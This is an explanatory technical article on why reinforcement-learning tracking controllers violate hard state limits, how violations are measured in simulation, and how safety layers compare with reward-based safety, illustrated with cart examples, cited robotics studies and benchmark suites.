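# Learned Controllers and Hard State Constraints: Why Violations Occur, How They Are Measured, and Whether External Safety Layers Prevent Them Better Than Rewards

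## What are a tracking controller, a hard state constraint and a safety layer?

A tracking controller is a rule, usually run as software, that makes a machine follow a prescribed course over time, such as a flight path for a drone, a speed profile for a train or a temperature curve for a chemical reactor. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, can produce such a rule without an engineer writing it by hand. Most machines also have limits they must never cross. A robot arm must not swing into the person next to it, and a reactor must not overheat. A machine can track its course closely and still cross those limits, so researchers have tried two broad remedies. One builds safety into the objective that training optimises, and the other places a separate component, called a safety layer, between the learned rule and the machine. Finding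 out which prevents more violations mostly requires experiments, though part of the answer follows from elementary mechanics.

### The control loop

Control engineers describe a machine by its state, the list of numbers that sums up its present condition. For a cart on a straight track the state has two entries, position p and speed v. The command is the quantity that the controller sets, here the cart's acceleration u. The dynamics are the law that turns the present state and command into the next state. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review written for both control engineers and machine-learning researchers, express it as

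xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

where k counts time steps, x is the state, u is the command and w is random noise. Many times a second, sensors measure the state, the controller computes a command, the motors carry it out, and the loop starts again. The reference is the state that the machine ought to have at each moment. Tracking means making the state follow the reference, and the usual score is the distance between them, averaged over the run.

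Two conventional controllers serve as baselines for learned ones. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) multiplies the tracking error by fixed gains, which an engineer computes beforehand from a linear model by weighing squared error against squared control effort. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan a short stretch of motion at every step, applies only the first command, and then plans again from the new measurement. Unlike plain LQR, MPC can include limits on the state as constraints on the plan.

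### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning, the controller is called a policy. It is a learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps the measured state to a command. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from MPC by when the optimisation happens. MPC optimises while the machine is running, whereas a learned policy is an explicit function of the state whose parameters an algorithm has adjusted beforehand through interaction with the machine or a simulator.

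The reward is a number that the designer attaches to each step, and for tracking it is typically the distance to the reference with a minus sign in front. Training does not maximise the reward of a single step but the discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

in which the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Dynamics and policy may both involve chance, so the quantity that training tries to raise is the expected return, meaning the average over many runs. One such run, from a starting state to a time limit or an early stop, is an episode.

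During training, the algorithm has to explore by trying commands whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and it adjusts the policy after seeing the rewards. During evaluation, the parameters stay fixed, and the experimenter measures how the finished policy behaves on fresh episodes. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) divides the methods it surveys into those that aim for a safe policy at the end of training and those that also require every intermediate policy to be safe. A violation in a simulator wastes some computing time, but a violation on a real machine may destroy it.

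The training algorithms proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) appear repeatedly in the methods that *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) tabulates. PPO improves the policy in small steps and discourages any update that would change it too much at once. SAC reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for keeping the commands somewhat random, which sustains exploration. PPO's standard objective is the return, and SAC's is the return plus this bonus, so neither has a separate term for safety. If the designer does not include a limit in the reward, the limit affects training only if it happens to affect the reward in some other way.

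### Three meanings of "safe"

Much of the literature imposes a weaker requirement than "must never cross". Kushwaha and Biron separate three requirements that often share a name. To state them, let S be the set of permitted states. For a cart that must not pass the 1 m mark, S contains every state with p ≤ 1. A violation is any moment when the state is outside S. The cost c is a signal, separate from the reward, that records unsafe behaviour at each step. In the simplest case, it is 1 at steps with a violation and 0 otherwise.

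The weakest of the three is a limit on average cost over an episode of n steps:

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, and d is a budget the designer chooses. Researchers call the task of maximising reward under such a budget a constrained Markov decision process.

A second requirement limits the probability of violation:

P(xₖ ∈ S for every k from 1 to n) ≥ 1 − δ

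With δ = 0.05, at least 95% of episodes must pass without a single violation. The hard state constraint drops both the average and the probability:

xₖ ∈ S for every k, in every episode

Suppose a policy runs for 1,000 episodes, and in 20 of them the cart spends 40 steps beyond the limit. The average cost is 0.8 steps per episode, so the policy meets a budget of d = 1. It also meets the probability limit with δ = 0.05, since only 2% of episodes contain a violation. But it breaks the hard constraint in those 20 episodes. A second policy that crosses the limit for exactly one step in every second episode has a lower average cost, 0.5, but fails the probability limit because 50% of its episodes contain a violation. A budget on average cost does not distinguish many brief excursions from a few long ones. For a machine that breaks on first contact, the number of episodes with any excursion is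 the relevant measure.

The requirements are still related. An episode with a violation contains at least one violating step, so the share of such episodes cannot exceed the average number of violating steps per episode. A budget of d = 0.05 therefore implies the 95% guarantee. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that a suitable cost limit can imply the probability limit without being equivalent to it. However, the implication requires an undiscounted cost, and the usual formulation discounts cost just as it discounts reward. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 adds less than 1% of its undiscounted cost to the sum.

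The probability version can apply to each time step separately, as in Brunke and colleagues' formula, or require the whole trajectory to stay in the safe set, as in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If each step is safe with probability 0.999 and the steps are independent, a 500-step episode avoids violations only about 61% of the time. Real violations tend to cluster, which makes the true figure higher, but a per-step percentage alone is still a poor measure of safety over a whole run.

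### Limits on commands and limits on states

Some limits are easy to enforce, whatever the controller. A motor can deliver only so much force, and a line of code can hold the command inside that range. For a cart with acceleration between −2 and +2 m/s², the line is

u = max(−2, min(2, u_proposed))

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on safety layers for aircraft and other machines, points out that this kind of clamping keeps any control law's commands within their limits. Clamping works because software chooses the command directly.

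The software can only control the cart's acceleration, so it cannot set p back to 1 m once the cart has gone past. Acceleration changes the speed, and speed changes the position, so a command affects the position with a delay that depends on how fast the cart is already moving. Clipping does not solve this, because it would reduce a proposed +5 m/s² to +2 m/s² and the cart would still accelerate towards the limit. The same difficulty affects the voltage in a power grid and the temperature in a chemical reactor. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) includes both among its examples and describes hard limits of this sort as difficult for learning and often left to external mechanisms.

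### A cart that is inside its limit and already lost

The cart makes the difficulty exact. Its position must stay at or below 1 m, and its acceleration lies between −2 and +2 m/s². At speed v, full braking brings it to rest in v/2 seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so its stopping distance is

(v/2) × (v/2) = v²/4

Suppose the cart is at p = 0.8 m, moving towards the limit at v = 1 m/s. It needs 0.25 m to stop but has only 0.2 m. Even if the controller brakes as hard as it can, the cart passes the 1 m mark after about 0.28 seconds, still moving at roughly 0.45 m/s, and comes to rest at 1.05 m. The cart is still within the limit when braking starts, but no controller, learned or conventional, could prevent the violation from there. The highest safe speed at 0.8 m is √0.8, or about 0.89 m/s, because the cart then needs exactly 0.2 m to stop. At 0.5 m the highest safe speed is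 1.41 m/s, and at 0.99 m it is only 0.2 m/s.

This is a standard example in control theory. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, use it to show why the limit alone is the wrong thing to check, and what to check instead. For the cart, their condition is

p + v²/4 ≤ 1 when the cart moves towards the limit (v > 0), and p ≤ 1 otherwise

The states that satisfy this inequality form a control-invariant set, meaning that from any state in the set, some permitted command always keeps the system inside it. While v is positive, p + v²/4 changes at the rate v(1 + u/2), which is zero at u = −2. A cart that starts in the set and brakes fully therefore stays in the set until it stops, and it can then remain at rest. When p + v²/4 equals 1 and the cart is moving forward, full braking is the only command that keeps it in the set.

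The condition p ≤ 1 does not meet the definition by itself, because when the cart is at p = 1 with any forward speed, no permitted command can keep it within the limit.

A system usually has many control-invariant sets. The states in which the cart stands still at or before 1 m form one, but it is useless for tracking because it allows no movement. The largest one inside the limits is called the viability kernel, and the condition above describes it exactly for this cart. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) derives the same parabola for a robot approaching a wall. It also notes that an MPC plan of finite length can satisfy the position limit at every planned step and still end in a state from which a violation is unavoidable. From 0.8 m and 1 m/s, a plan that looks 0.2 seconds ahead and brakes fully ends at 0.96 m, which is within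 the limit, but the cart crosses the limit less than a tenth of a second later. The remedy is to require that the last planned state lie in a control-invariant set.

School algebra is enough to find the set for the cart, but not for most machines. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the standard numerical method typically could not go beyond four state variables, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. In his dissertation, Derajić handles 13 state variables by training neural networks to approximate the set's boundary. An exact solution is not tractable at that size, so he has nothing exact to compare the networks with and tests the result by simulating runs. The set also depends on the dynamics. If a heavier load cut the cart's braking to 1.5 m/s², the highest safe speed at 0.8 m would fall from 0.89 to 0.77 m/s, even though the limit itself stayed the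 same.

### Two places to put safety

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, sorts safe reinforcement learning into methods that shape the reward, methods that add a second cost function, and methods that block unsafe actions while the system runs. The first two act on the training objective and together make up reward-based safety. For the cart, the designer might subtract 10 from the reward at every step beyond 1 m, end the episode there, or set a budget for such steps. In each case, training still produces a single policy, and nothing checks its commands once it is in use.

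A safety layer is any component outside the policy that checks each command and blocks or changes unsafe ones. The two main kinds are shields, which engineers compute from a finite model of the system, and safety filters, which adjust a continuous command only as much as safety requires. On the cart, a safety layer would allow a proposed acceleration if the cart could still stop in time afterwards, and otherwise replace it with braking.

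A safety layer can also work with a controller that isn't learned. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed a model of the aircraft, but not of the pilot, who was the controller in this case. Safety layers and penalties differ most in this need for a model, because a layer has to predict a violation, while a penalty can be applied after one is detected. For the cart, the layer's prediction is only as accurate as the figure of 2 m/s² for the brakes.

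## Why does a controller trained to track well break state limits?

A learned controller with no safety layer can break a limit for six reasons, some of which come from the reward, some from the physics of the machine, and some from the way training works. Distinguishing them matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, more training reduces the errors of a partly trained policy, but it makes violations worse if the reference itself crosses the limit.

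### The reward has no term for the limit

Suppose the cart's reference is a sine wave with an amplitude of 1 m, r(t) = sin(ωt), and the cart must stay between −0.95 m and +0.95 m. The reference is outside these limits whenever |sin(ωt)| exceeds 0.95. Around each peak, that is the case for arccos(0.95) ≈ 0.318 radians on either side. A full cycle of 2π radians has two peaks, one at each end of the track, so the share of time outside is

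(4 × 0.318) / 2π ≈ 0.20

A perfect tracker therefore violates the limit at 20% of time steps. A tracker that reaches only 0.97 m at each peak violates it at 13%, and one that reaches only 0.95 m never does. Over this range, the violation rate rises as tracking improves.

Staying inside the limits would reduce the reward only slightly. With a reward of exp(−2e²) per step, where e is the tracking error in metres, perfect tracking earns 1. If the cart follows the smaller wave 0.95 sin(ωt), its error never exceeds 0.05 m, and it loses at most 1 − exp(−0.005) ≈ 0.005 per step, or about 0.0025 on average. But the policy with the highest return still crosses the limits, because nothing in the reward offsets even that small loss. In practice, the randomness of training can easily hide a difference of a quarter of a percent, so chance may decide whether a particular policy stays inside.

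The same pattern appears in experiments. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), plain SAC earned a higher average return than SAC with a safety filter, even though its violation rate was about thirty times as high.

Training increases the reward as written, whether or not it captures what the designer intended. Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026) encountered this problem in *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, where a simulated underwater vehicle follows a 10 m pipeline around one right-angle corner. Their reward measured progress by projecting the vehicle's position onto the pipeline, segment by segment. In one episode, the vehicle cut the corner and received credit for 9.31 m of the route without coming within 1.86 m of the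 corner. They fixed this by withholding credit for the second segment until the vehicle had come close to the corner. Leaving a state limit out of the reward is the same kind of omission, but it is harder to notice because the tracking score looks excellent.

### The best operating point lies on the limit

A reference that reaches the limit without exceeding it can also cause violations. A reactor may produce the most at its highest permitted temperature, and a late train makes up the most time by running at the speed limit. If a controller holds the state at the limit and disturbances push it equally often in both directions, the state is outside the limit about half the time.

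Setting the target slightly inside the limit makes violations less frequent. If disturbances are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a target 2 cm inside the limit leaves 2.3% of steps outside it, and a target 3 cm inside leaves 0.13%. No finite margin reduces this to zero, because a normal distribution has no largest value. A hard constraint is therefore achievable only if the disturbance has a known bound.

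Reinhardt, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025) give a small example with such a bound in *MPC4RL*, a software package that uses reinforcement learning to tune the parameters of an MPC. The state has two entries. The first must stay between 0 and 1, and its reference is 0, so the target is the lower limit itself. At each step, a random disturbance between −0.1 and 0 pushes this entry down. The MPC includes the limit but allows its plan to violate it with a penalty, and its initial model omits the disturbance and has somewhat wrong dynamics. Before training, the first entry repeatedly falls below 0.

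Reinhardt and colleagues then used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run cost of each command in each state, to adjust the MPC's cost function and model over 30 episodes of 100 steps. Penalties for violations made up most of the cost in each episode. After about 20 episodes, the parameters had settled and the controller kept the state a short distance inside the limit. Violations stopped once a constant correction in the model grew slightly larger than the average disturbance.

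The disturbance can subtract up to 0.1 from the state, so the controller has to aim for at least 0.1 to guarantee that the state never crosses the limit. The disturbance subtracts 0.05 on average, so aiming for 0.1 leaves the state an average of 0.05 above its reference. The MPC learned to accept this tracking error because training penalized violations as well as tracking error. Penalizing tracking error alone would have pulled the state back towards 0.

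### The controller arrives too fast

A reference can always stay within the limit and still lead the cart into a state from which it cannot brake in time. For example, with the cart's limit back at 1 m, a sine-wave reference with amplitude 1 m and ω = 2 radians per second never exceeds the limit. On its way up, it passes 0.5 m at 1.73 m/s. A cart that matches its position and speed there needs 0.75 m to stop, so even with full braking it reaches 1.25 m.

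The reference can turn around in time only because it decelerates at up to 4 m/s², twice the cart's limit of 2 m/s². The fastest sine of this size that the cart can follow safely has ω = √2, or one cycle every 4.4 seconds. Training takes later errors into account, so a policy might learn to brake before the reference does. But it would brake early to reduce tracking error, and a brief overshoot past 1 m adds little to that error.

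Overshoot also happens when the motors have plenty of force left. One of the conventional controllers that Chin and colleagues tested uses feedback linearisation, which means that it computes the forces acting on the vehicle from a model and cancels them. What remains is a simple equation for the tracking error e,

ë + k_d ė + k_p e = 0

in which ė and ë are the error's first and second rates of change, and the engineer chooses the gains k_p and k_d. Starting from rest, the error goes to zero without overshoot if k_d² ≥ 4k_p. For the distance to the pipeline, Chin and colleagues used k_p = 3 and k_d = 2.5, which does not meet this condition, and the equation gives an overshoot of about 4% of the initial error. Doubling k_p makes the vehicle respond faster and raises the overshoot to about 15%. In the run they logged, this controller dipped to roughly 1.15 m from the pipeline when its target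 was 1.2 m. The limit was 1.0 m, so the dip did no harm, but with the target on the limit it would have been a violation.

*Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) simulated flights among fixed obstacles and found that, even with a safety filter, both the reference speed and the acceleration limit affected the clearance. The smallest clearances were between 0 and 1 mm, which leaves hardly any room for sensor error or motor delay.

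### The policy has seen few states near the limit

A policy is an approximation, and training fits it to the states that come up. Reiter and colleagues set out the basic update behind many of these algorithms, called temporal-difference learning. The algorithm keeps an estimate V(s) of the long-run cost of being in state s. After a step with cost l that leads to state s′, it corrects the estimate:

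V(s) ← V(s) + α(l + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here α is a small step size and γ is the discount factor. In continuous control, V is usually a neural network. The algorithm makes these corrections only at states it has sampled, and the network extrapolates everywhere else.

A good tracker spends most of its time close to the reference, so unless the reference runs along the limit, states near the limit become rarer as training goes on. The policy then gets the least training in the states where a mistake does the most damage, and errors there hardly affect the average error. If 1% of the training steps lie near the limit, errors there can be ten times as large as elsewhere and raise the average by only 9%.

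In *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2025) show how much harm an approximation can do, although their experiment didn't use reinforcement learning and rare states were not the main problem. They trained a neural network to imitate an MPC that steers a robot around a circular obstacle at constant speed. Over 500 runs of 100 steps, the imitator was inside the obstacle at 861 steps, or 1.7%. A controller that used a learned estimate of future costs to compute the best command at every step was inside at 185 steps. Some of these violations were unavoidable because the robot started too close to the obstacle.

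The imitator failed because the MPC can pass the obstacle on either side. If the training examples contain both left and right turns from the same spot, a network that minimises squared error outputs their average, which is straight ahead. Milios and colleagues also mention sparse data near the limits as a difficulty, and they let their MPC exceed the limit for a penalty partly so that it can supply examples from there. A network they trained on the estimated future costs instead of the MPC's commands was inside the obstacle at only 108 steps. The imitator still had the lowest tracking cost of the three, 0.21 against 0.22 and 0.23, presumably because driving through an obstacle keeps a robot closer to its line than driving around it.

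### Exploration tries unsafe commands

When a controller has only a few possible commands, it commonly explores by choosing the one that currently looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. When commands are continuous, algorithms usually add noise to them. For two of their algorithms, DDPG and TD3, Chin and colleagues used noise with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.20 on a command that ranges from −1 to 1. Full thrust was 40 newtons per thruster, so 0.20 corresponds to about 8 newtons.

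Even a little noise can make the cart violate its limit. Suppose the policy has learned to brake fully at the last possible moment, and the algorithm adds symmetric noise to its command of −2 m/s². Half the time, the noisy command calls for harder braking than the cart can deliver, so nothing changes. The other half of the time, the cart brakes too weakly and can no longer avoid a violation. The chance of getting through ten such steps without this happening is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The resulting overshoot may be tiny, but it still violates a hard constraint.

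Experimenters can switch exploration noise off for evaluation, as Chin and colleagues did, so exploration mostly explains violations during training. Wrong initial parameters can also cause violations during training. Reinhardt and colleagues added no exploration, but their controller still broke the limit in its early episodes for this reason. Without exploration, a policy may also never come near the limit during training, and so never learn how to act there.

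### The machine differs from the simulator

Most policies learn in a simulator, and no simulator matches the real system exactly. If the cart's brakes respond 0.1 seconds late, a cart moving at 1 m/s travels an extra 0.1 m before it starts to slow, so its stopping distance grows from 0.25 to 0.35 m. The highest safe speed at 0.8 m falls from 0.89 to 0.72 m/s. A policy that learned to brake at the last moment in a simulator without the delay will brake too late every time.

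Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, measured how a similar omission affects tracking. They trained one quadrotor policy in a simulator whose motors respond instantly and another in a simulator with motor lag and thrust limits, then tested both policies with the lag and limits present. The policy from the simple simulator had an average position error of 0.856 m, compared with 0.164 m for the other. They suspect the first policy had learned to jump between extreme commands, which the lagging motors could not follow. A conventional controller tuned in the simple simulator had an error of only 0.234 m.

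The kind of mismatch seems to matter a great deal. When Kunapuli and colleagues varied the drone's mass, inertia and thrust-to-weight ratio over a 20% range, a policy trained without any variation had an error of 0.124 m, barely worse than the 0.119 m of a policy trained with it. They set no position limits, so the experiment did not measure violations. But a safety margin based on the errors of about 0.12 m in the simple simulator would have been badly wrong for the drone with realistic motors.

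### How much of this is due to learning?

Only two of these causes, exploration and a lack of practice in rare states, are specific to learning. The rest would affect any controller designed without the limit. The sine calculation holds for any perfect tracker, and plain LQR accounts for the limit no more than a tracking reward does. Learning can still make a shared problem worse, as the results with motor lag show.

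MPC has an advantage here because an engineer can write the limit into the optimisation. Reiter and colleagues write that reinforcement learning struggles with safety, while MPC can guarantee that constraints hold relative to a particular model. However, Reinhardt and colleagues' untrained MPC broke a limit that was in its optimisation, because its model was wrong and the limit was soft. An MPC without the limit in its optimisation has no guarantee of respecting it.

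Chin and colleagues' comparison includes an MPC of the latter sort. They tested four learned and six conventional controllers on the same simulated vehicle. The target distance from the pipeline was 1.2 m, the minimum permitted distance was 1.0 m, and a tilt of more than 75 degrees counted as a flip. The tracking error below is the root-mean-square error (RMSE) from one run with obstacles in fixed positions. The percentages are shares of 30 episodes with randomly shifted obstacles.

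| Controller | Type | RMSE (m) | Reached the end | Closer than 1.0 m | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | learned | 0.146 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) | learned | 0.142 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TD3 | learned | 0.055 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DDPG | learned | 0.375 | 63.3% | 0% | 30% |
| PID (feedback on the error alone) | conventional | 0.215 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Feedback linearisation | conventional | 0.231 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
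| MPC | conventional | 0.177 | 80% | 6.67% | 0% |

TD3 had by far the lowest tracking error, but it never finished the route. It followed the first straight stretch almost perfectly, then stopped at the corner until time ran out, so its error covers only the half of the route it travelled. DDPG commanded much larger thrusts than the others and flipped in nine episodes.

MPC tracked more closely than PID, yet it was the only controller to break the minimum distance. Its optimisation penalised squared deviation from the 1.2 m target but contained no constraint at 1.0 m. Chin and colleagues attribute the breaches to its short planning horizon of 20 steps (one second). The short horizon may well have contributed, but a longer one would still not have made the planner treat 0.99 m as forbidden and 1.01 m as allowed. MPC's 6.67% breach rate is two episodes out of 30, from a single tuning of each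 controller, which is too little evidence to rank it below the controllers with no breaches.

The clean records of PPO and TRPO also need careful interpretation, because these policies did not learn from tracking alone. Their target lay 0.2 m inside the limit, a breach ended the training episode, and Chin and colleagues chose which version of each policy to keep by a score that penalised breaches and flips. The experiment also supports conventional control less than its discussion suggests. Chin and colleagues write that feedback linearisation matches or exceeds the accuracy of PPO and TRPO, but in their results its error is more than 50% larger.

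Kunapuli and colleagues examined whether such comparisons are fair. They found that researchers had often optimised the learned controller for the test task but tuned the conventional one by hand, sometimes only for hovering, and had often given the conventional one no proper information about where the reference was going next. Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the same objective, training trajectories and preview of the reference. Their conventional controller was a geometric controller, which has two nested feedback loops with eight adjustable gains. Over 1,000 runs on a quadrotor, average RMSE was 0.119 m for the learned controller and 0.158 m for the geometric one, a much smaller gap than earlier work had claimed.

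Even that gap is hard to interpret, because RMSE combines the error during the initial recovery with the error that remains afterwards. The learned controller recovered faster from being off course at the start, but it kept a small permanent offset, while the geometric controller's error went to zero, so longer runs would have favoured the geometric controller. For a state limit, the direction of the offset matters more than its size. RMSE squares the errors, so it gives the same score to a drone that settles 3 cm below a ceiling and one that settles 3 cm above it, although only the second violates the limit, and does so at every step.

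The largest error in a run doesn't solve the problem either. The greatest distance from the pipeline was about 1.91 m for all ten of Chin and colleagues' controllers, because the vehicle started roughly that far away. In the sine example, the tracker with an RMSE of zero is outside the limits 20% of the time, while the one that follows the smaller wave has an RMSE of 0.035 m and no violations.

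## How are violations counted in simulation, and what does a count of zero prove?

Tracking error does not show whether a controller stayed inside its limits, so violations must be measured separately. Eight measures are in use, and two of them can rank the same pair of controllers in opposite order. Even a perfect score on all eight is weak evidence of safety if the test was small or easy.

### The measures

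The cart's position pₖ must stay at or below 1 m. Its margin at step k is the distance left to the limit, hₖ = 1 − pₖ, which is negative during a violation. The depth of a violation is dₖ = max(0, −hₖ), which is zero when the cart is within the limit. Each step lasts Δt seconds. With a safety layer, it also matters whether the command that reaches the machine differs from the one the policy proposed, and how much a safety filter relaxed its own constraint at that step, which is the slack sₖ.

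| Measure | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps in violation | steps with dₖ > 0, divided by all steps | depth, and whether the violations fall in one episode or many |
| Share of episodes with any violation | episodes with some dₖ > 0, divided by all episodes | depth and duration |
| Largest depth | max dₖ | how often violations happen |
| Depth summed over time | Σ dₖΔt | the difference between long shallow violations and short deep ones |
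| Smallest margin | min hₖ | everything except the single worst moment |
| Cumulative count in training | training steps with dₖ > 0 | whether the violations had stopped by the end |
| Intervention rate | steps with a changed command, divided by all steps | how large the changes were, and whether they were necessary |
| Share of steps with slack | steps with sₖ > 0, divided by all steps | whether a violation followed |

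If a run has a violation, the smallest margin to the limit is the largest violation depth with a minus sign. If it has none, the largest depth is zero however close the cart came to the limit, but the smallest margin still distinguishes a clearance of 1 mm from one of 20 cm. An intervention rate of zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the policy never proposed a dangerous action or that the safety layer failed to detect the ones it did propose.

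A machine with several limits needs a separate measure of violation depth for each, because centimetres past a wall can't be added to degrees of excess tilt. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) keeps a running sum of depth for each limit and requires every sum to be exactly zero.

Two ten-second runs of the cart show how the measures can conflict. In run A, the cart creeps past the mark, rests at 1.01 m and creeps back, spending four seconds beyond it. In run B, the cart crosses the mark at 0.8 m/s under full braking, stops at 1.16 m after 0.4 seconds, and accelerates back to the mark in another 0.4 seconds.

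| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps in violation | 40% | 8% |
| Largest depth | 1 cm | 16 cm |
| Depth summed over time | about 4 cm·s | 8.5 cm·s |
| Any violation in the episode | yes | yes |

Run A is five times as bad as run B by the share of steps in violation, but run B is sixteen times as bad by the largest depth. Summed depth also ranks B as worse, but if A had stayed outside for nine seconds, its sum would have been about 9 cm·s and A would have ranked as worse. If a wall stood 5 cm beyond the mark, only B would hit it. If the mark is the edge of an area that people walk through, A's four seconds outside may be the greater danger. Published measures can disagree too, as in the study of Koopman barrier filters on a simulated quadrotor.

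### Setting up a fair test

A sound evaluation fixes the limits in physical units before training, because "at most 1 m" means the same thing in every experiment, unlike a relative cost. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) reports cost as a fraction of each task's budget. In a task where a ball has to circle between two boundaries, one algorithm scored 0.97, which met the benchmark's requirement even though the algorithm had used 97% of the cost allowed for leaving the safe zone.

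The next choice is where the episodes start. A cart that starts at 0.8 m with a speed of 1 m/s will violate its limit whatever the policy does, and Curcio and colleagues warn that a badly chosen starting region can include such states. They begin with a small ellipsoid of states that an approximate linear model shows to be safe, then enlarge it in stages as the policy improves. The choice was easier for Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, because their car-following task has a known formula for the states from which a collision is unavoidable. They excluded those states and still covered about 96% of the states where braking can prevent a crash. Wide coverage matters because almost any policy would pass a test in which every cart starts at rest in the middle of the track.

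Violations during training and during evaluation should be counted separately. Gronauer ignores violations during training and tests only the finished policy, with exploration noise switched off. This makes sense if the policy learns in a simulator and is then moved to a machine. If it learns on the machine, the cumulative count during training is the one that matters. Gronauer also tried many settings for each algorithm and reported the one with the highest return among those that met the cost limit. This selection favours settings that did well by chance, so the final count should come from new runs made after the setting is chosen.

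If there is a safety layer, the experimenter runs the same starting states with the layer on and with it off. Suppose the policy violates the limit in 30% of episodes without the layer and in none with it. Then the layer prevented those violations, and the machine depends on it. If the policy alone violates the limit in only 0.5% of episodes, the layer had few violations to prevent, and a count of zero with it on is weak evidence that it works.

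Testing robustness takes more than one type of disturbance. The simulator *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) can add noise or sudden jolts to commands and measurements, push the machine with outside forces, and change its masses and lengths. One policy, trained against adversaries that interfered with its commands, balanced a pole on a cart well when its commands were noisy but was less robust when the pole had a different length.

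Violations can also happen between control steps. If the simulator checks the cart's position every 0.1 seconds, the cart can cross the mark and return between checks without a recorded violation, although with at most 2 m/s² of acceleration it can get no further than 2.5 mm past the mark. But a drone flying at 5 m/s covers half a metre between checks, so it can fly straight through a post 30 cm wide without a recorded violation. Kresse and colleagues therefore compute every state the machine could pass through between two updates. With this check, they found 21 cases in their docking task where no command was safe all the way to the next update, and they had to change the controller's behaviour a step earlier.

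Finally, every violation count needs the tracking error beside it, because a cart that never moves stays within its limit but doesn't follow the reference. The certificate that Curcio and colleagues produce covers both safety and performance, since a test run fails if the policy breaks a limit or if its reward falls below a stated minimum. Yuan and colleagues include a task whose reference goes outside its limits, like the sine wave in the previous section, so either number alone would be misleading.

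### Episodes that end at the first violation

Simulations often end an episode as soon as the machine breaks a limit, which can make the share of steps in violation a misleading measure. Suppose episodes instead run for the full 500 steps, and in half of them the cart crosses the limit at step 101 and stays outside for the remaining 400 steps. The share of steps in violation is then 40%.

If the same policy now runs in a simulator that stops each episode at the first violation, five of ten episodes run for 500 steps and five stop after 101. That makes five violations in 3,005 steps, or 0.17%.

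If an episode ends at the first violation, each failed episode contributes one violating step, so the share of violating steps mostly reflects how long the cart lasts before it fails. A policy that always fails at step 500 scores 0.2%, and one that always fails at step 10 scores 10%. Stopping early also hides how far past the limit the cart would have gone, and the tracking error covers only the steps before the failure. The share of episodes with a violation is unaffected as long as the time limit stays the same, so it is the safest measure for comparing experiments that treat failures differently.

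### What the benchmark suites record

Of the common benchmark suites, safe-control-gym most closely matches tracking under hard limits. It has three machines: a cart with a pole, a quadrotor that moves only up and down, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The up-and-down quadrotor is essentially the cart from the first section with gravity added. The controller either holds a machine still or makes it follow a trajectory, and the suite checks every limit on states and commands at each control step. Yuan and colleagues report the fraction of time in violation and the root-mean-square tracking error. The suite's main weakness is that its machines are simple.

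*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers more variety, with 16 algorithms tested in 54 environments where robots run, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding obstacles or keeping their speed down. However, its formal requirement is a limit on expected discounted cost, not a hard state constraint. In the task closest to tracking, a robot is rewarded for moving along a circle that lies partly outside the permitted region.

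*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) provides 72 predefined tests with robots including swimmers, drones and arms. Safe-control-gym has a trajectory-tracking task, although the paper describes it as supporting only navigation. GUARD includes a task in which the robot chases moving targets, but none with a fixed reference trajectory. It records reward, cost and cost rate, and many of its comparisons divide these by the values for TRPO, which has no safety constraints. A normalised cost of 0.05 could therefore mean one violating step per episode or fifty, depending on TRPO's own cost. Zhao and colleagues set the target cost to zero for every safe algorithm and report that zero violations remained hard to achieve.

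Some GUARD hazards are regions the robot can drive through, while others are solid. A robot can stay inside a drive-through hazard for hundreds of steps, and each step may add to the violation count. A solid hazard would have stopped the robot, so the same mistake can produce very different counts.

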